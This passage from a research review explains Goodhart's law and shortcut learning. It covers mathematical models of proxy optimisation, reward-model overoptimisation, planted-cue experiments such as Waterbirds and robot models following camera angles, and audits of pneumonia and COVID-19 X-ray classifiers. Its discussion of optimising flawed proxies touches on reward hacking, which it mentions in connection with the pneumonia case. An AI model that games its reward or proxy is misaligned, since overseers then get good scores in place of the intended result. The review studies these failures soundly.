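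El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation shows how an error like this might arise in practice. They compared 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm that differed in how strongly they reacted to a user's answers. The proxy was an estimate of the user's satisfaction that understated how much past recommendations swayed the user. Its correlation with the true goal was 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the proxy scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

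### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes of ever stricter selection into four cases.

| Case | What happens as the proxy rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
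| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum |

Under these definitions, the normal error gives a benign case. The heavy-tailed error gives a weak one, because the expected goal value returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined the terms differently a year earlier. They called Goodhart's law weak if the correlation among top candidates falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative, which would make the normal case weak and the heavy-tailed case strong.

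The main purpose of the 2025 paper is to drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When the two are jointly normal, this changes little. The expected goal grows in proportion to the proxy score, at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The numerator is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful.

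Dependence between the goal and the error matters much more when the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors occur mostly when the goal is small. Selecting for the proxy then drives the expected goal to zero, which is the strong form of the law. In this construction, the expected goal at very high proxy scores is lower when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the goal is low. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², candidates with proxy scores above 100 have an expected goal of about one ten-thousandth, compared with about one hundred-millionth if the chance is 1/x⁴.

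El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm when its error depends on the goal. In their worst case, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker at lower values. The expected value of the goal then falls towards minus infinity as the proxy rises.

A light-tailed error can cause trouble too. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error, so the expected goal stays below 1 however high the score. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre candidates those with higher goals need smaller errors to reach the same score.)

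Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which should be reassuring if the errors are independent of the true goal. But experiments with other reward models have found that heavy optimisation lowers performance on the true goal. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of the goal, though they do not rule out heavy tails that their search missed.

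### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of features people care about. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The proxy includes only some of these features.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. Designers can measure the first two features more easily, so the proxy is their sum. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero.

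| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by reducing that feature slightly in order to increase one the proxy includes.

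Under their main theorem, which is more pessimistic, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, some feature missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of possible states must satisfy a compactness condition, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below the chosen level. The result does not depend on which features the designers leave out or on how the optimiser works.

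Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reply, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One of Neth's examples has two features, x and y, with true utility x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Maximising the proxy, which is x alone, leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, where true utility was 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is not enough to show that maximising the proxy does harm. The theorem's result depends on a feature the proxy omits being able to fall much lower, which the floor at zero prevents here. Compactness is also too strong a condition, since it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, and a proxy can fail even when utility has a lower limit.

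Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may benefit from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

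Actual Balance is a better guide to when a proxy does harm, because it compares the outcome with where people are now. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, the system could give up diversity entirely and still raise utility from 16 to 17.3 by dividing its resources evenly among the other three features. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance does not hold. Maximising the proxy still does harm, because it removes diversity and well-being together.

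A proxy can fail even if it includes every feature that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, as the owners do, but trades them off differently. The manager may produce as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction altogether.

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with people's values almost everywhere. At a railway junction with two switches, for example, people rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but rates the crash at 1, a strong optimiser will choose the crash. For continuous worlds, they prove that such a proxy exists however small the permitted disagreement, because one can always add a very narrow spike to the proxy's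 ratings at the worst state. The proof shows only that disastrous proxies exist, and they say that the one it uses is not natural and that they do not know how often training would produce anything like it.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

An independent, light-tailed error is one safe case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two more, which involve changing what the optimiser may do.

If the optimiser must leave the features the proxy omits exactly as they are, and the proxy values the included features correctly under that restriction, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The restriction is hard to enforce because there may be no complete list of the features to protect.

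The designers can also keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the utility it yields per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of a feature with value s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so shifting resources towards revenue is worthwhile. Midway, all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and any further shift loses utility, so stopping there gives the best possible outcome. In general, a proxy made of the most sensitive features is safe for small changes, as long as the optimiser does not waste resources. If the designers keep updating the proxy to cover the most and least sensitive features, and hold the others fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

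Neth objects that this requires the designers to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop optimising when true utility starts to fall, which only requires the designers to know whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, since the harm may come late or have some other cause.

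Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more formally for limited optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, to stay safe under a very capable optimiser, a fixed proxy would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the designers want. Their theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this only by letting outcomes within a group share a value, while different groups stay unrelated. Real preferences are more structured than that, so the true requirement may be lower.

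They also state what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designers provide, there is some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation that does better than not optimising at all, provided that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. In the table for the heavy-tailed error, the best score to stop at is about 3. The law gives no way to find that point without measuring the goal.

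### What these models leave out

All of these models take the proxy as given and do not describe how a learner represents it or which mechanism the learner finds. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the neglected features get worse because the optimiser takes resources away from them. A classifier that relies on the ground may never have learned to recognise animals, so it need not have lost that ability.

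El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply their mathematical model to supervised learning. The proxy is a trained model's average loss on its training examples, and the goal is its expected loss on new data from the same source. This describes overfitting but doesn't capture shortcuts, because a shortcut does well on both measures.

If the goal is instead accuracy on conflict cases, such as cows on sand, the shape rule scores 98% on both the proxy and the goal, while the ground rule scores 99% on the proxy and 0% on the goal. Choosing the rule with the higher proxy score then gives the lowest possible goal score, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Heavy tails cannot be the cause, since no score can exceed 100%. The failure comes entirely from dependence, because the proxy overstates the ground rule's goal score by 99 points but matches the shape rule's.

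But this calculation starts with two finished rules. If training could reach only the shape rule, the same photographs and the same proxy would do no harm. Estimating how likely the bad outcome is requires a probability for each rule that training might produce, which Cross and colleagues say is missing from their own model. They suggest giving simpler rules a higher probability, but point out that the probability of any particular rule then depends on the language used to measure simplicity. The comparison of the shape and ground rules in bits also depends on that language.

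## Controlled experiments: shortcuts planted in training data

Experimenters can build a shortcut themselves to measure how often training ends with the rule based on the ground instead of the one based on shape. They choose a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as a background, and arrange the training data so that the cue predicts the label. After training a model in the usual way, they test it on examples where the cue disagrees with the label or is assigned at random, and see how far accuracy falls.

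The drop in performance needs a comparison, because a bird in front of an unfamiliar background may be harder to recognise whatever the model has learned. A careful experimenter therefore also trains a model on data in which the cue predicts nothing, and gives both models the same test. If only the first model fails, the planted cue caused the failure. Pfungst needed trials in which Hans wore the blinders but could still see for the same reason.

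### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind that has become standard. They cut birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasted them onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell water birds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from land birds (all other species). The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background.

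| Group | Training images | Does the background match? |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | yes |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | yes |
| Land bird on water | 184 | no |
| Water bird on land | 56 | no |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so there are enough conflict cases to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set. The average is therefore what designers would see if they tested on a random sample of data like their training data.

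They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. They trained it further on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the conflict cases. The network beat that rule on both measures, so it was using something about the birds. But it classified all of the conflict cases in its training data correctly and far fewer of the new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised many of the training cases. Sagawa and colleagues found that after a single pass through the training data, the network's average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was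 6.7%, close to what the background rule would give. The mathematical accounts predict this order, in which the network learns the shortcut first and the conflict cases later.

### Simple features against complex ones

Waterbirds shows that a network uses the background, but it is hard to say in what sense a forest is simpler than a bird. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made datasets in which simplicity has an exact meaning: a feature is simpler if the best rule based on it needs fewer straight pieces. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. In the first position, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49 positions, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes several thresholds.

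To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features across the examples, so that those features no longer carried any information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result was the same for a wider network trained with 249 complex features. When the simple feature was removed, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had been large enough, and had enough data, to learn them.

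A second version of the test used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. 0 always appeared above a car and 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures by the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the vehicles.

In the experiments so far, the simple feature was at least as good a predictor as the complex ones, so relying on it did not lower the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that the best single threshold on it was right 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, was still right 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes reached between 94% and 95% accuracy on new data and fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. An extensive search over training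 settings did not help, but the networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature.

Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than they could reach using the noisy feature alone. They had presumably memorised many of the examples that the feature left undecided, as a large network can do with conflict cases. The 5% of errors did lower the ordinary test score, whereas a model can easily rely on a shortcut without changing that score.

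### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is one of several things that can make a feature easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples on which it gives the correct label. Its availability is whatever makes a model use it more than its predictivity justifies.

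Each example combined two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature, into a list of 100 inputs. Scaling up the shortcut's contribution, a step called amplification, made the shortcut more available. Passing a feature through several layers of a random network before combining it made that feature less available, because a model had to undo the scrambling.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. For further tests, Hermann and colleagues used a shortcut with an amplification of 64 and a predictivity of 85%, against 90% for the intended feature. Because the two features are correlated in this data, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut, though it gives the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight.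 Hermann and colleagues therefore score a network by how much more it relies on the shortcut than the best classifier does. When the shortcut is less predictive than the intended feature, a positive score means that the network overuses the shortcut, but not necessarily that the shortcut dominates.

They then represented the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square in a picture. An image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels.

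| Experiment | Easier feature | Harder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, lists of numbers | one threshold, 95% predictive | seven bands, 100% predictive |
| Hermann and colleagues, lists of numbers | amplified 64 times, 85% predictive | not amplified, 90% predictive |
| Hermann and colleagues, pictures | circle, larger by a factor of 4, less than 90% predictive | square, 90% predictive |

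In all three settings, the networks overused the feature in the middle column.

The effect grew with the number of layers and was nearly absent in linear models. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for very wide networks with one hidden layer and under several approximations, that a common type of nonlinear network is biased towards the more available feature, while linear networks are not. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied heavily on an amplified shortcut. The difference is probably in the data. The examples used by Puli and colleagues also contained random numbers, which let the model memorise the conflict cases. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the 100 inputs contain only the two features, so a linear model has no such details to memorise.

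Tests on Waterbirds help explain why the background should be easier to use than the shape of an animal, a question the theory left open. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict cases fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. This result alone would be a circular argument for availability, since it infers that the background is easy to use from the network's overuse of it. But accuracy on conflict cases also rose when they made the birds larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. So the background's area and colour are part of what makes it easy to use.

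A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label may be harder to separate in a real network than in the design of an experiment. Lim and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to measure availability inside trained networks, and found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

### A feature can be learned and not used

These experiments show what a network's answers depend on, but not whether the network failed to learn the intended feature or learned it and gave it too little weight. Theories in which the shortcut removes the pressure to learn anything else, such as gradient starvation, suggest that the network failed to learn it.

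Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found considerable evidence for the latter. In ResNet-50, for example, the earlier layers turn a picture into 2,048 numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to score each label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks of this kind on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

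| Training birds on a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one trained without any conflict cases. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a conflict case, the bird and the background shift the total in opposite directions, and the background's contribution is often larger.

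If that is the problem, changing the weights in the last layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set with equal numbers from every group, about 500 images for Waterbirds. They did the same for CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, and for two language datasets. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the cue. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the cue. The researchers also ran a harder test in which the earlier layers had trained without the rare groups.

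| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Trained without the rare groups | Trained without them, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

All of these figures are worst-group accuracies. On images, the improved results match those of the best methods of the time, which retrained the whole network. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the model no longer relied on a cue that is right 95% of the time.

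Worst-group accuracy can also understate what a network has learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights tenfold during training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 74.9% to 24.1%. Replacing the last layer of the network trained with the higher penalty raised its accuracy to 88.0%, so the rest of the network had already learned most of what it needed to recognise the birds.

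But much of that ability came from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, not from Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a new last layer, it reached 88.7%. A network trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 pictures, which may be too few to learn what birds look like. CelebA has more than 160,000, and there a new last layer raised the network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%. The unchanged ImageNet network with a new last layer reached only 73.1%. CelebA is therefore the better evidence that ordinary training can teach the intended feature while a shortcut is available.

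Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. If the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks got every conflict case wrong, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. A new last layer gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

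Even the successes need a control, because a network may contain general information about shapes without having learned anything about clothing. A network trained only on the top digits reached 92.1% on clothing with a new last layer, about the same as the network that saw the clothing in training. The result was much clearer when the digit matched the label in 99% of the pictures instead of all of them. In all three versions, including the cars and trucks, the network with a new last layer did nearly as well as one trained on the bottom halves alone.

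A network can learn the intended feature when only one example in a hundred is a conflict case, the same share as in the cow and camel collection. If there are no conflict cases and the intended feature is much harder to learn, the network may not learn it at all. In either case, retraining the last layer does not fix the original training signal, since someone still has to know what the shortcut is and collect conflict cases. Without those cases, the score would still not show that the network had learned features it did not use.

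Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to label the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background matched in 95% of training images and 36.1% when they always matched, almost the same as in the original task. The background therefore had no clear advantage over the bird for these networks, which complicates the idea that backgrounds are naturally easier to learn. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so training on it probably made birds unusually easy to pick out. If so, a feature's availability depends on what the network has already learned as well as on the images.

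### Where in the network the shortcut is

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights on the features rather than to the features themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested how far that is true. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers each and trained pairs of networks side by side. One network in each pair saw "clean" data, in which the cue was random, and the other saw "skewed" data, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. The two networks shared some of their blocks, which let the researchers measure, for example, how a network performs when its first five blocks have learned from skewed data and only its last layer from clean data.

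On Waterbirds, with 127 of every 128 training pictures skewed, a ResNet-18 misclassified 18.2% of clean test pictures, compared with 2.1% after training on clean data. Replacing its last layer with one trained on clean data removed about two thirds of the extra errors, leaving an error rate of roughly 7%. Across the four kinds of network, the share removed was between 67% and 80%. The remaining extra errors came from the earlier layers, which represented the birds less well than they would have after clean training.

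More surprisingly, the reverse combination, with the first five blocks trained on clean data and the last layer on skewed data, produced almost no extra errors on Waterbirds. A last layer can overuse the background only if the earlier layers encode it in a form the last layer can easily use, and layers trained on clean data apparently do not. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single block contains the shortcut. Earlier blocks mostly encode the cue, while later blocks, especially the last layer, account for most of the loss of the intended feature.

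They trained the last layer together with the others, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it after training, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Both sets of results still suggest that most of the intended feature survives training with a shortcut, although the loss is substantial.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Most of these experiments use classifiers with two labels, so every mistake on a conflict case matches the shortcut's answer. A robot can fail in many ways, so experimenters can check whether it is following the cue or just performing badly.

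Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In their main experiment, a simulated robot arm learned two tasks that involved a bowl in different places. Each task had its own camera angle, so a model could tell which task to do from either the instruction or the angle. Gerigk and colleagues then paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle for the other. They measured how often the robot followed the instruction and how often it attempted the task that matched the camera angle. They call the second measure the shortcut rate.

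| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Shortcut rate, crossed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

These are averages over three training runs with the largest difference in camera angle. π0 and SmolVLA both did badly on crossed pairings, but their success rates alone would make them look much more alike than they are. π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA never did and usually failed in some other way, perhaps because the unfamiliar view made the movement harder.

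The instruction and the camera angle never conflicted in the demonstrations, so nothing in them favoured following the instruction over the camera angle. Models differed in how often they took the shortcut. Using an older version of SmolVLA's component for processing images and text (SmolVLA-V1) raised the shortcut rate, as did omitting its earlier training on robot movements (SmolVLA-VLM). π0 and π0.5 are much bigger than SmolVLA but were no less prone to the shortcut.

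In a second simulation, the robot had to place a cube on the left or the right, and the cue was the background colour. Every model except SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 100% on crossed pairings, although they succeeded on familiar pairings 90% to 97% of the time. SmolVLA-VLM had followed the camera angle in 17% of cases but now followed the background every time, so a model's resistance to one cue does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

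Gerigk and colleagues also used a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or right. When the cup's colour was the only visual cue to the task, SmolVLA-V1 followed it instead of the instruction in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background was a second cue, it followed the cues in 100% of them. Adding the towel raised SmolVLA's rate from 0% to 27.5%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the jump for SmolVLA-V1 is hard to attribute to chance.

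To see how the cue took effect, they blocked individual sources of information at each layer and measured whether the planned movement shifted towards the cue or the instruction. Visual information shifted the plan towards the cue in the early layers of all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. As with the birds, the outcome depended on how much weight the competing information received later in the network. They also tested a change to training that made most models follow the instruction much more often.

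### What planted cues leave open about natural ones

Planted cues are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what they are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have relied on partly artificial data because features have no general, rigorous definition and are easier to define when someone has planted them. In an ordinary collection of photographs, nobody has listed the cues, and several may overlap.

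Even a constructed dataset can contain a cue that its designers did not intend. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training pictures show land birds, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that answer. Lim and colleagues found that this imbalance acted as a shortcut alongside the background. Both shortcuts point to the wrong answer for water birds on land, so some of the errors people attribute to the background may come from the imbalance.

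Experimenters also choose how strong the cue is. Experiments with an amplification of 64 or a perfect match show that a network can prefer the worse feature, but not how often such conditions occur in real data. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely.

Some evidence suggests that networks encode different shortcut cues in different layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared a digit blended into the corner of a picture with the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA, which they strengthened by selecting photographs. In one six-block network, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digit but only 14% of the encoding of the CelebA cue, which occurred mostly in the fifth block. A remedy that works on a patch in the corner may therefore act on the wrong layers for a cue that is part of a face.

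Natural cues may also be harder to undo. Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When texture and shape disagree, a standard ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures, while training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%. On this measure, retraining the last layer achieved only a small part of the gain from training the whole network, although it worked well on Waterbirds.

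Finally, a natural cue can be partly legitimate. When Kirichenko and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, its accuracy improved on unusual backgrounds but fell slightly on the original photographs, because real backgrounds carry information about what is in front of them. In Waterbirds the background is irrelevant by design, so researchers don't have to decide how much a network may rely on it.

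## Audits of trained classifiers in medicine, vision and language

In Waterbirds, the experimenters knew that the background was the shortcut because they had pasted it in. Someone auditing a finished classifier has to find out which cues it relies on. They can test it on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital, where an accidental cue is less likely to match the label. They can also remove or replace part of the input and see whether the answers change, as Pfungst did with the blinders. A third method is to calculate which parts of an input contribute most to the output and show them on a heat map, often called a saliency map.

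All of these methods can mislead. Scores may fall at a new hospital because its patients are different, and testing there will not reveal a cue that exists at both hospitals. An image with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the answer, but not which feature of that part the model used. Good audits therefore combine methods and include a control.

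### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained a standard image network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested it on new patients. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

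They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
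| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The pooled score is higher because it also depends on comparisons between images from different hospitals, and knowing which hospital each image came from helps a great deal with those comparisons.

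Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. When each pneumonia image is paired with each image without pneumonia, ranking by hospital therefore orders roughly 73% of the pairs correctly and 2% incorrectly. In the other 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and random ordering gets half of them right.

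A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

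Training on a single hospital's patients does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

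A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
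|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network scored about as well at Indiana as on new patients from the two hospitals where it was trained. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network scored on new patients from those two hospitals, which is strong evidence that it was using the hospital to make predictions. The evidence that this harmed performance at Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the scores there could easily be off by 0.09.

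In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. The shortcut may not have made it worse at detecting pneumonia than the others, but it did make 0.931 a very poor forecast of its performance elsewhere. Part of the fall to 0.815 may have other causes, since Mount Sinai had sicker patients and more readily labeled possible pneumonia as positive. Some writers class the case as reward hacking, although nobody involved was trying to game a score.

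### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

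The researchers trained their own networks in the same way as the published ones and audited those instead. The positive images came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from NIH. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the researchers eventually built and audited hundreds of models.

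The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations for this gap, but it remained when they used simpler networks and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image edges and the markers for left and right. The researchers therefore swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. With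 just one pair of images, the exact effect sizes mean little, but the test confirms that the markers could change the network's answer.

Collecting the data more carefully did not solve the problem. The positive and negative images in the Spanish data came from the same region and were published by the same research team, but networks trained on them also did well on new images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere.

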